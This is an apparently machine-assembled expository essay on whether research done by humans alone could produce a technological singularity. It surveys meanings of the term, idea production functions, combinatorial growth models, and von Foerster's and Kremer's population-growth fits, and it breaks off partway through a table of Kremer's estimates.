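# Could Human Research Alone Produce a Technological Singularity?

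## What would count as a singularity without machine researchers

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. Most current accounts focus on machines, following the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". But the idea of runaway progress is older than Good's argument and did not begin with machines. People developed farming, the steam engine and the transistor without machine researchers, and they used earlier inventions to make later ones. Whether that process could run away with humans doing all the research depends on economics, population and the limits of human attention.

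The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of a friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. The trend seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* is similarly broad, covering the whole industrial revolution since the mid-eighteenth century. He saw a limit on the geographical and political room that had kept technological progress safe, rather than on progress itself. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches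 no single value, not even infinity. Taken literally, the phrase suits an unpredictable future better than an infinitely fast one, but Ulam did not say whether von Neumann meant it literally.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the word in a narrower sense than von Neumann, who seemed to him to have "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without minds greater than human ones the world would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. This definition rules out a singularity without superhuman minds, but Vinge also made a forecast about how far human research could go, which evidence can support or contradict. If machine intelligence proved out of reach, he expected computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed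 for further improvement. The period would look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress".

### Three testable meanings

The philosopher and futures researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Only two, self-improving intelligence and the emergence of superintelligence, plainly require minds beyond those of present-day humans. An entry on the LessWrong forum credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a coarser division into three schools: accelerating change, which he associates with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who proposed the "law of accelerating returns"; the event horizon, associated with Vinge; and Good's intelligence explosion.

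Without machine researchers, "singularity" still has three meanings that evidence can test. The first is a finite-time singularity, in which a measured quantity, such as population or output, follows a curve that would reach infinity on a definite date. The second is a growth jump, a lasting move to growth many times faster than today's. The third is a loss of comprehension, in which change exceeds people's ability to follow it, whatever the growth rate.

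### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. At 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years and can keep doing so forever. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

The physicist Didier Sornette and his co-author Peter Cauwels work through a simple case. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, start with a population of two that grows at 2 percent a year, and let the growth rate double each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second half as long, the third half as long again. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

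34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 34.65 × 2 = 69.3 years.

The table sets their example beside the same population growing at a steady 2 percent.

| Years elapsed | Growth rate from then on, accelerating case | Population, accelerating case | Population, steady 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 34.65 | 4% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 51.98 | 8% | 8 | 5.7 |
| 60.64 | 16% | 16 | 6.7 |
| 64.97 | 32% | 32 | 7.3 |
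| 67.13 | 64% | 64 | 7.7 |
| 69.16 | 1,024% | 1,024 | 8.0 |

For half of the period nobody could tell the two cases apart, and most of the difference appears in the last few years. A short historical record is therefore rarely enough to show whether growth is hyperbolic.

In the smooth version, the growth rate climbs continuously instead of in steps, and the quantity reaches infinity sooner, after 50 years. The usual equation is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the quantity, k is a constant and r fixes how strongly size feeds back into growth. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When r equals 1, growth is exponential. When r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a finite date. In the smooth version of the table's example, r equals 2 because the percentage growth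 rate is proportional to A.

Growth can also speed up forever without any such date. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A log A, A grows as a double exponential: its percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every moment. Aghion, Jones and Jones make the same distinction for whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates increase without bound but stay finite at any point in time, while a "Type II" explosion produces infinite output in finite time. Growth rates must rise fast enough to produce a singularity, so a record of rising rates does not by itself show that a curve is heading for one.

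Sandberg found few if any people who thought infinite progress plausible, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls a strict mathematical singularity physically impossible. As Ord explains, the formula must stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity, but that date doesn't show what happens instead. Growth might level off, as exponential growth does when it turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve, or the system might crash, which is what Sornette and Cauwels look for in financial markets. A claim about a finite-time singularity therefore means that a hyperbola fits some stretch of history better than an exponential does, and that this trend had to end or will have to.

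Ord adds a physical condition that is especially hard for human research to meet. Every feedback loop takes some time to complete one round, which he calls its generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some fixed length, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Ord has AI development in mind, but people are an extreme case, since they need about two decades to grow up and more years to train. In the table's accelerating case, the third doubling takes under nine years, so that case would already have broken down if each doubling had to wait for a new generation of researchers. Some loops are faster. A better microscope, for example, helps scientists who are already working, though people still have to build it, use it and understand the results.

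### Growth jumps

A jump in the growth rate does not have to involve an infinity, and such jumps have happened before. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek give the Industrial Revolution as an example of a permanent increase in the growth rate, from near zero to over 2 percent a year worldwide, and distinguish this from continuous acceleration. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years in the era of hunting and gathering. He estimates that farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and that world output now doubles about every 15 years, roughly 60 times as fast as farming populations did. Hanson calls both transitions singularities, and both happened without machine researchers.

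The older numbers are weak. Hanson reaches the quarter of a million years by taking a rise from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans over 2 million years and supposing that growth was fairly steady in between. Others read much the same history as one continuous acceleration with no distinct jumps. Still, his ratios give an idea of scale. A third jump of the same proportions would cut the doubling time of the world economy from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's own figure, a week to a month, is shorter than his ratios imply.)

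A lower bar would be growth ten times faster than today's. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that US growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, so a tenfold jump would mean about 20 percent a year and an economy that doubled every three and a half years. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers growth of 20 to 30 percent, but only after machines have taken over the essential tasks and human work is no longer the bottleneck. To count as human-made, a jump of that size would have to happen while human work was still the bottleneck.

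### Change that people cannot follow

Loss of comprehension can happen without a finite-time singularity or a growth jump. One person can learn only so much in a lifetime, so if the stock of knowledge keeps growing, even at a constant or falling percentage rate, the share that any one person can master shrinks. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that nobody could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. If, for illustration, the subject then grew at a constant 2 percent a year while human capacity stayed the same, that third would become a twelfth after 69.3 years.

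Vinge (2007) came close to describing a singularity without machine researchers in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk about futures without superintelligence. He cited "Edelson's Law", a half-joking rule that the number of important insights people fail to make grows exponentially with time. He blamed the pace of technology and "the failure of merely human minds to keep up". He suspected that even if progress slowed, biologists' databases would fill faster than anyone could analyse them.

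This is the loosest of the meanings, and it becomes trivial without a threshold. No individual has followed the whole of science for a long time, and few people would call the twentieth century a singularity for that reason. It matters more whether specialists collectively still keep track, with someone reading and checking new findings and connecting them with what others know. Keeping track is also different from predicting, since people may understand each invention as it arrives and still have no idea what the next decade will bring.

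### What human-driven research includes

Human-driven research is research in which people choose the problems, form the ideas and judge the results, using computers only as tools. A chemist who runs a simulation to test a hypothesis is doing human-driven research if she came up with the hypothesis herself, but not if a program supplied it. Ord mentions a case from 2022 in which researchers used AI to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. They set the problem and judged the answer, but the central idea came from the program's search, so the work falls outside the definition. As AI systems take on more of this work, the term fits past research and a hypothetical future better than current practice.

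People with enhanced abilities are harder to classify. Vinge (1993) thought that computers and networks already amplified human intelligence, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He included closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect, among the possible routes to his Singularity. In his 2007 definition, people use technology to "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. So even by Vinge's standard, people could in principle bring about a singularity by changing themselves.

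A useful way to separate human from machine researchers is to ask whether they can be copied. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital is copyable, and Hanson points out that making capable machines would take much less time than raising and educating new workers. A scientist with better schooling, a memory-enhancing drug or favourable genes still has to grow up and train, and there is still only one of her. Her work remains human-driven as long as her own mind chooses the problems, forms the ideas and judges the results. A computer emulation of her brain would think as she does, but it belongs with the machine researchers because its owner could run a thousand copies.

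### What to measure, and the main answers

Technology has no natural unit, so economists usually infer its growth from output. If a factory makes 2 percent more goods than last year with the same workers and machines, something other than labour and capital accounts for the increase. For a whole economy, this unexplained part is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is only a rough measure of technology, since it also reflects better management and errors in the statistics, and it misses benefits that never get a price. Research effort is the number of people doing research, or spending on research adjusted for what researchers cost. Economists link technology growth to research effort through an equation called the idea production function.

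Whether a singularity has occurred can depend on which quantity is measured, because one component of technology can improve explosively while the output people produce with it grows at an ordinary rate. Aghion and colleagues calculate that computing speed rose by a factor of about 10^11 between a British code-breaking machine of 1943 and the fastest supercomputer of 2016, and observe that economic growth did not accelerate. Jones makes the same point about desktop computers, which have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s but have not made their owners 100 million times more productive.

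Four answers recur in the literature. The first is that runaway growth was already under way and stopped only when population growth slowed. The economist Michael Kremer gave this view its standard form in 1993, with a model in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation had already described world population as a hyperbola, and Sandberg dates the break from that pattern to the 1970s. The second answer is that growth stays steady, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, where a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. The third is Charles Jones's 1995 reply that new ideas become harder to find, so growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. The fourth is Vinge's view that none of these would be a singularity, because the word applies only once something smarter than present-day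 humans is doing the thinking.

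## Growth models and the conditions for runaway progress

The same equation can produce Romer's steady growth, Jones's fading growth, or a finite-time singularity, depending on the value of one exponent. Each part of the equation represents an assumption about how people find new ideas.

### Why ideas can feed on themselves

Romer (1990) built the model in *Endogenous Technological Change* on the distinction between rival and nonrival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, and nonrival if it does not. The design for a lathe is nonrival because any number of workshops can use it at once, while the lathe itself can serve only one at a time. A person's ability to add is also rival, because she can be in only one place and cannot solve many problems at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs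 almost nothing compared with creating it. A design also remains available after its inventor dies, unlike her skills.

Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte hard disk. If the firm builds a second factory and hires a second set of workers, it doubles its output of storage without any new design work. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and produced a 30-megabyte disk, doubling every input would have tripled the output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

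Research makes later research more productive because researchers use existing ideas too. Increasing returns in factories alone would not have this effect. In Romer's model, a patent on a widget stops other firms from making widgets, but their inventors can still study the patent and learn something that helps them design a "wodget". All researchers can use the whole stock of knowledge at the same time. Romer compares an engineer of his own day with one who had the same years of education a century earlier. The later engineer gets more done because she can use everything people learned in between.

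He put this into one line:

dA/dt = δHA,

where A is the stock of designs, H is the number of researchers weighted by their education, and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δH, so a fixed body of researchers keeps technology growing at a fixed percentage rate forever. Romer did not present this as a discovery. Growth never fades because he made new designs exactly proportional to old ones, and he wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result". He chose the proportional form because it made the algebra easy and because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were shrinking.

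The same line implies that twice as many researchers should produce twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this, and he changed the model to fit. In the version that Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, sets out, the stock of knowledge and the number of researchers each get an exponent of their own. Divided by A and written with S for research effort, it becomes the idea production function:

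gA = α S^λ A^(−β).

The exponent λ is usually below one, because people who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery. The exponent β combines two opposite effects of past discoveries. They can make researchers more effective, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". They can also use up the easy finds, just as each fish caught from a pond of 100 makes the next one harder to catch. The table shows what β means for a single researcher when technology doubles.

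| β | New technology one researcher adds per year | Percentage growth from the same effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 times as much | doubles |
| 0 | twice as much | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | falls by 29% |
| 1 | the same amount | halves |
| 3 | a quarter as much | falls to an eighth |

Researchers can therefore become more productive in absolute terms as knowledge accumulates, even when β is positive. If β is 0.5, each researcher adds more than her predecessors did, but her additions grow more slowly than the stock of knowledge. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate rises only if doubling the stock more than doubles what each of them adds.

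### A fixed number of researchers

If S stays constant, then αS^λ is a fixed number and only A changes. Let technology start at A₀ and grow at first at the rate g₀. For any β other than zero, the solution is

A(t) = A₀(1 + βg₀t)^(1/β), with the growth rate g(t) = g₀/(1 + βg₀t).

When β is positive, the denominator keeps rising and growth slows. With β = 3 and initial growth of 1 percent a year, the growth rate halves in 33 years. Technology takes 233 years to double, compared with about 70 at a steady 1 percent, and the next doubling takes nearly 1,900 years. Technology keeps improving without limit, but each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

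When β is zero, the growth rate stays at g₀ and technology grows exponentially, as in Romer's model.

When β is negative, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero after 1/(−βg₀) years, when A becomes infinite. With β = −1 and initial growth of 1 percent, that happens after 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, and so on. This is a smooth version of Sornette and Cauwels's accelerating population, with knowledge in place of people. The exponent λ does not affect whether the singularity occurs, because with a fixed S, duplicated work only lowers the starting growth rate.

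In theory, growth reaches a singularity only if β is below zero, but in economic statistics a β slightly below or above zero would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, solved the same kind of equation for a machine that improves itself and found that the time to the singularity grows without limit as the exponent approaches the value that gives exponential growth. If β = −0.1 and growth starts at 1 percent a year, the singularity is 1,000 years away. After the first century, growth would have risen to 1.11 percent, while with β = +0.1 it would have fallen to 0.91 percent.

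That somewhat weakens an old objection to Romer's model, that it depends on the knife-edge condition that β is exactly zero. Jones adds that every model of steady exponential growth has a knife-edge condition somewhere, because some quantity has to increase in exact proportion to its current size. He sees little reason to expect this of ideas but finds it more natural for population, because twice as many people with the same habits will have twice as many children.

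### A growing number of researchers

Suppose now that the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. Taking logarithms of the idea production function and differentiating shows how the growth rate itself changes:

percentage change in gA per year = λn − βgA.

New researchers push growth up by λn, and the advance of technology drags it down by βgA. If β is positive, growth settles where the two cancel:

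gA = λn/β.

The table gives this steady rate for several values of n. The middle column uses values from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how machine researchers might speed up technology, which takes them from estimates for the US economy by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

| Growth in researchers, n | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | λ = 1, β = 1 |
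|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.33% | 0.31% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.67% | 0.63% | 2% |
| 4% | 1.33% | 1.25% | 4% |
| 30% | 10% | 9.4% | 30% |

Long-run growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on its size. If a government permanently doubles the number of researchers, growth speeds up temporarily and then returns to its old rate. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the doubling eventually raises the level of technology by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 26 percent, above what it would otherwise have been. The return to the old growth rate can be slow. If n is 1 percent, the gap between actual growth and its steady rate halves about every 70 years, so an economy can spend a century away from the rate in the table.

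Growth accelerates again if β is zero but the research workforce keeps growing. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* that the growth rate itself then grows exponentially. If technology started out growing at 1 percent a year, with n also at 1 percent and λ at one, it would be growing at 2.7 percent a year after a century and 7.4 percent after two. Technology still never becomes infinite in finite time, so this is what Aghion and colleagues call a "Type I" explosion. With β = −1, technology becomes infinite after 100 years if the workforce is constant, or after 69 if it grows at 1 percent a year.

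Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and other economists built models that keep Romer's steady growth while letting the number of researchers rise. In these models, which Jones reviews, a larger population invents more kinds of product, and researchers spread out across them. If the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population, the number of researchers per product stays constant and growth does not accelerate. Jones objects that this adds a second knife-edge condition. If products multiply more slowly than people, growth accelerates again, and if they multiply faster, research effort per product shrinks and lasting growth once more depends on population.

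### When technology adds researchers

So far the number of researchers has followed its own course. Runaway growth becomes possible even with a positive β if better technology brings more researchers. Let S be proportional to A^ε, so that ε measures how strongly the workforce responds: at ε = 2, doubling the level of technology leads to four times as many researchers. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

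gA proportional to A^(λε − β).

Growth fades if λε is below β, stays constant if the two are equal, and reaches a singularity in finite time if λε is above β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth fades at ε = 2. At ε = 4 the exponent is 1, and an economy that starts at 1 percent growth would become infinite in 100 years, just as it would with β = −1 and a fixed workforce. New ideas still become much harder to find at ε = 4, but the number of people looking for them grows faster than the difficulty.

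For most of history, food supplied the link. Suppose output equals A × N^(1−θ), where N is the population and θ measures how much production depends on a fixed area of land. Output per person is then A/N^θ, which falls as the population grows. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued that families grow whenever they have more than enough to live on. If so, the population rises until output per person is back at subsistence, where N is proportional to A^(1/θ). If a constant share of people come up with new ideas, ε equals 1/θ, so the feedback is stronger when production depends less on land. A θ of 1/4 gives the response of 4 in the example above, while a θ of 1/2 gives only 2.

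Jones illustrates the process with made-up numbers. A small population takes 1,000 years to find a new idea. With it, they can feed more people, so the population grows until living standards fall back to subsistence. The larger population finds its next idea after 800 years, and each later round is a little shorter than the one before.

Even this loop need not end in a singularity. Jones describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which technology growth rises with the logarithm of population instead of a power of it. The model includes the full Malthusian feedback, and ideas never get harder to find, yet output per person follows only a double exponential, which is finite at every date. The threshold λε > β applies only if technology growth rises with a power of population, which is an assumption about how research works.

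Birth rates also limit how fast technology can grow. The formula S = A^ε assumes that the workforce expands as soon as technology improves, but real populations can grow only so fast. If the number of researchers can grow by at most 4 percent a year, which is a generous assumption, then with λ = 1 and β = 3, technology growth cannot stay above 1.33 percent a year, however large ε is. In the example with θ = 1/4, that is enough to end the Malthusian trap, because output per person rises once technology grows more than a quarter as fast as the population. So when β is positive, a feedback loop that depends on human births may accelerate for thousands of years but cannot reach a singularity. When β is zero, the limit on workforce growth still rules out a singularity, but technology growth can accelerate for as long as the workforce keeps growing. A singularity is possible despite this limit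 only when β is negative.

Rising incomes then weaken the loop itself. In the demographic transition richer people have fewer children, so better technology no longer means more people, and ε falls to zero or below. Jones describes how population growth and income growth level out once a society is rich enough for this to happen. If population stops growing altogether, people still have new ideas, but technology no longer grows exponentially. (A shrinking population makes matters worse, and the historical evidence for the earlier loop, which Kremer tested, is a separate matter.)

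Wealth can still add researchers, because a rich country can afford to employ a larger share of its people in research. That makes ε positive again for a time. Because the share can't exceed one, increasing it can raise growth for decades but can't sustain it forever.

### What a tenfold speed-up would take

The equation also shows what a jump in growth would require, even without a singularity. Let λ = 1 and β = 3, and suppose TFP is growing at 1 percent a year and the goal is 10 percent a year for a decade.

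At the start, technology has not yet changed, so ten times the growth takes ten times the researchers. Over the next ten years, technology grows by a factor of e^(0.10 × 10) = e, or about 2.7. Ideas are harder to find at the higher level, and holding growth at 10 percent takes e^3, or about 20, times as many researchers at the end of the decade as just after the initial jump. In total:

10 × e^3 ≈ 201.

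To keep growth at 10 percent after the jump, the research workforce has to grow by 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. If it instead stayed at 201 times its original level, growth would drop to 5 percent after just over three years and to 2.5 percent after ten.

With β = 1 the requirement would be 27-fold, and with β = 0 it would be only the initial tenfold jump. Keeping β at 3 but lowering λ to 0.75, which represents more duplication of effort, raises the requirement from 201-fold to almost 1,200-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a similar calculation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, in which research effort jumps 21.5-fold and then grows 40 percent a year for ten years, a total increase of about 620-fold. The same paper puts the number of working researchers at roughly ten million, so even the 201-fold increase would mean two billion people in research.

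### Growth by combining ideas

The idea production function does not specify where ideas come from. Another family of models starts from the observation that many inventions combine things that already exist, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things. Ten objects can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. A hundred objects can form 4,950 pairs and more than 10^30 combinations. If ten million people had each tested one of these combinations every second since the universe began, they would have tested fewer than four in a million.

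*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) used this arithmetic to explain how knowledge can build on itself. Its model resembles an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones, then crosses those as well. The supply of possible ideas soon becomes so large that it no longer limits growth. Growth then depends on how many of those ideas people can develop into something usable, so Weitzman did not conclude that growth must explode.

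The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues leave that limit out. Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that lies one step away from what already exists, and the equation named after it counts those steps. As *The TAP equation* (2022) explains, the objects may be molecules and species or patents and songs. In its simplest form, if M objects exist today, the number tomorrow is

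M + α × (number of combinations of M objects) = M + α(2^M − 1),

where α is the chance that any one combination yields something new. In the version by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman that the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes, larger combinations succeed less often than pairs. If the chance shrinks by a constant factor with each added component, the total still grows exponentially with M.

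In the continuous-time version, M reaches infinity on a finite date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives the waiting time as 2^(−M₀)/(k ln 2), where M₀ is the starting number of objects and k combines the chance of success with the pace of trials. In the step-by-step version, M is always finite because it is a sum of finitely many finite terms, but *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, describes the numbers as rapidly becoming unimaginably large. For example, if there are ten objects at the start and α is set so that a new one at first appears about every twenty years, there are between 14 and 15 objects after 29 yearly steps, 30 after 32, and more than 60,000 after 33. The number for the year after that has over 19,000 digits.

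The table compares four rules for how many new objects appear, to find which assumption causes the explosion. All four start with ten objects and a rate of 0.05 new objects a year, and treat time as continuous.

| Rule | New objects per year | Objects after 100 years | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People test a fixed number of combinations | 0.05 | 15 | steady addition, fading percentage growth |
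| The number of tests rises in proportion to M | 0.005M | 16.5 | exponential |
| A fixed share of all pairs succeeds | 0.0005M² | 20 | infinite in year 200 |
| A fixed share of all combinations succeeds | 0.05 × 2^(M−10) | none: already past its singularity | infinite in year 29 |

Pairs alone are enough for a singularity, so the vast number of larger combinations isn't essential. Combining objects doesn't by itself cause one, since people also combine objects under the first two rules. The explosive rules share the premise that a fixed fraction of all possible combinations succeeds every year, which means that somebody or something tries them in proportion to their number. Molecules in a warm pond may do that, because they collide without anyone's attention, but people have to choose a combination, build it and see whether it works.

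Once testing takes people's time, the combinatorial model becomes the idea production function again. If each researcher tests a fixed number of combinations a year, the number of new objects each year is proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S/M. This is the case λ = 1 and β = 1, in which growth slows if the workforce is constant. Better instruments could let each person test more, but a singularity would require testing capacity per person to more than double every time the stock of objects doubles. That is the condition β < 0 again, so Weitzman's question about processing is essentially the same as Jones's question about β.

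Counting objects also overstates progress if most of them are worthless. Jones cites a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who responded to one such calculation by asking how many of the combinations were "like chicken ice cream". In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones formalizes the objection by treating each combination of ingredients as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw. N ingredients give 2^N recipes, and output depends on the best recipe found so far. If very good recipes become exponentially rarer as productivity rises, the best of 2^N draws improves only in proportion to N. Adding ten ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by about 1,000 but raises the productivity of the best one only as much as the previous ten did. Jones thus gets ordinary exponential growth from a combinatorial explosion in the number of recipes.

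Supporters of the adjacent-possible equation cite its fit to history, but that fit is weak evidence for a singularity. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) reports a rough fit to the growing complexity of molecules, living species and human tools, and treats the range of cases as a sign that the equation captures something fundamental. However, a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise also fits Lee's double exponential, which has no singularity, and a jump from one steady growth rate to another can look much the same. The equation is also sensitive to loss. Under the pair rule in the table, the initial stock of ten would shrink instead of exploding if more than 0.5 percent of objects fell out of use each year.

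### What theory leaves open

None of these derivations gives the value of β. Romer wrote that whether opportunities in research are petering out is an empirical question that "this kind of theory cannot resolve". He was defending β = 0, but the remark applies equally to Jones's positive β and to the negative β that a singularity with a fixed workforce requires.

The value also depends on what one counts. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. Suppose a fixed team finds ten such ideas every year. The percentage growth in its stock of ideas fades, so β is 1 if A stands for the number of ideas. Productivity, however, grows exponentially, so β is 0 if A stands for productivity. The team and its work are the same in both cases. (A finite-time singularity is sturdier: a quantity that reaches infinity on some date does so on the same date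 if one measures its square root or its logarithm.)

Economists who estimate β from productivity figures usually also assume that growth in ideas translates one for one into growth in output. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) objects that regulation or a change in market structure could slow output growth even if research goes as well as ever. It also points out that a β chosen separately for each industry and period can fit any data, which makes the equation hard to refute.

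The exponent also isn't guaranteed to be constant. Jones admits that economists use the equation for its elegance and have little reason to believe it is correct. He can imagine one discovery leading to many others and raising research productivity for a long time. He can equally imagine a field getting stuck, and gives the travel time from New York to San Francisco as an example.

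## Long-run records of population and output

For most of history nobody counted researchers or measured productivity, so the longest evidence on runaway progress consists of estimates of population and, less directly, output. If more people produced more ideas, and those ideas in turn supported more people, these records should show hyperbolic growth. Several authors have found such growth, and their curves reach infinity at dates from 2004 to 2078.

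### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They thought human populations might grow differently from other animal populations because people can communicate. Researchers usually assumed that crowding slows an animal population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, because more animals compete for the same food. In the article's game-theoretic argument, creatures that cannot communicate play a game of all against all, in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and if the ties become strong enough, the whole population acts as one player with nature as its opponent. A larger coalition should be better at warding off hazards and improving living conditions,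 so its growth rate should rise with its size.

They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which reaches infinity at the date t₀. To estimate the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another source. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

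with an error of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. Because k is so close to one, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, at roughly 0.55 percentage points a year for every billion people. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before t₀. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, using evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

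The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that it is hopeless to assume constant conditions and to urge people to act on population growth. The article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold births level with deaths and keep families to slightly more than two children.

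The table compares the formula with the actual population. The twentieth-century figures are based on milestones listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the 2023 figure comes from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
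|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | just over 4 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | just under 8 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.06 billion | 26% |

For about three decades, the actual population exceeded the formula's prediction. The prediction overtook it around 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, thinks the equation began to falter that year. On 13 November 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many countries were worried about low birth rates.

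The formula failed because it made growth depend on population size alone. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The formula required growth of more than 2.1 percent a year from 1980 onwards. Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did leave this out, but von Foerster's article urged people to have fewer children and mentioned laws and taxes as ways to bring this about.

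### Kremer's two tests

Von Foerster's fit shows how population grew, but not whether new technology was the reason. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, linked the two by combining nonrival ideas with Malthus's assumption that the level of technology limits population. His model predicts that the population growth rate was proportional to population for most of history, and he tested this on a series going back to one million BC.

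Kremer compared the growth rate between each pair of neighbouring estimates with the population at the start. This avoids having to choose a doomsday date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer found the growth rate rising with population to the power 1.22 (standard error 0.11) in the data up to 1960. Doubling the population would then multiply its growth rate by about 2.3.

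His figures are easy to check by hand. The table uses Kremer's population estimates, as used in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), and the closely related ones in DeLong (1998). If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant. Von Foerster's formula gives a value of 0.55.

| Period | Population at start | Yearly growth | Growth in percentage points per billion people |
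|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% | 1.1 |
| 5000–3000 BC | 5 million | 0.05% | 10 |
| 3000–1000 BC | 14 million | 0.06% | 4.5 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 2.4 |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.26 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 0.36 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 0.50 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% | 0.71 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% | 0.68 |
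| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% | 0.37 |
| 1950–1999 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.71 |

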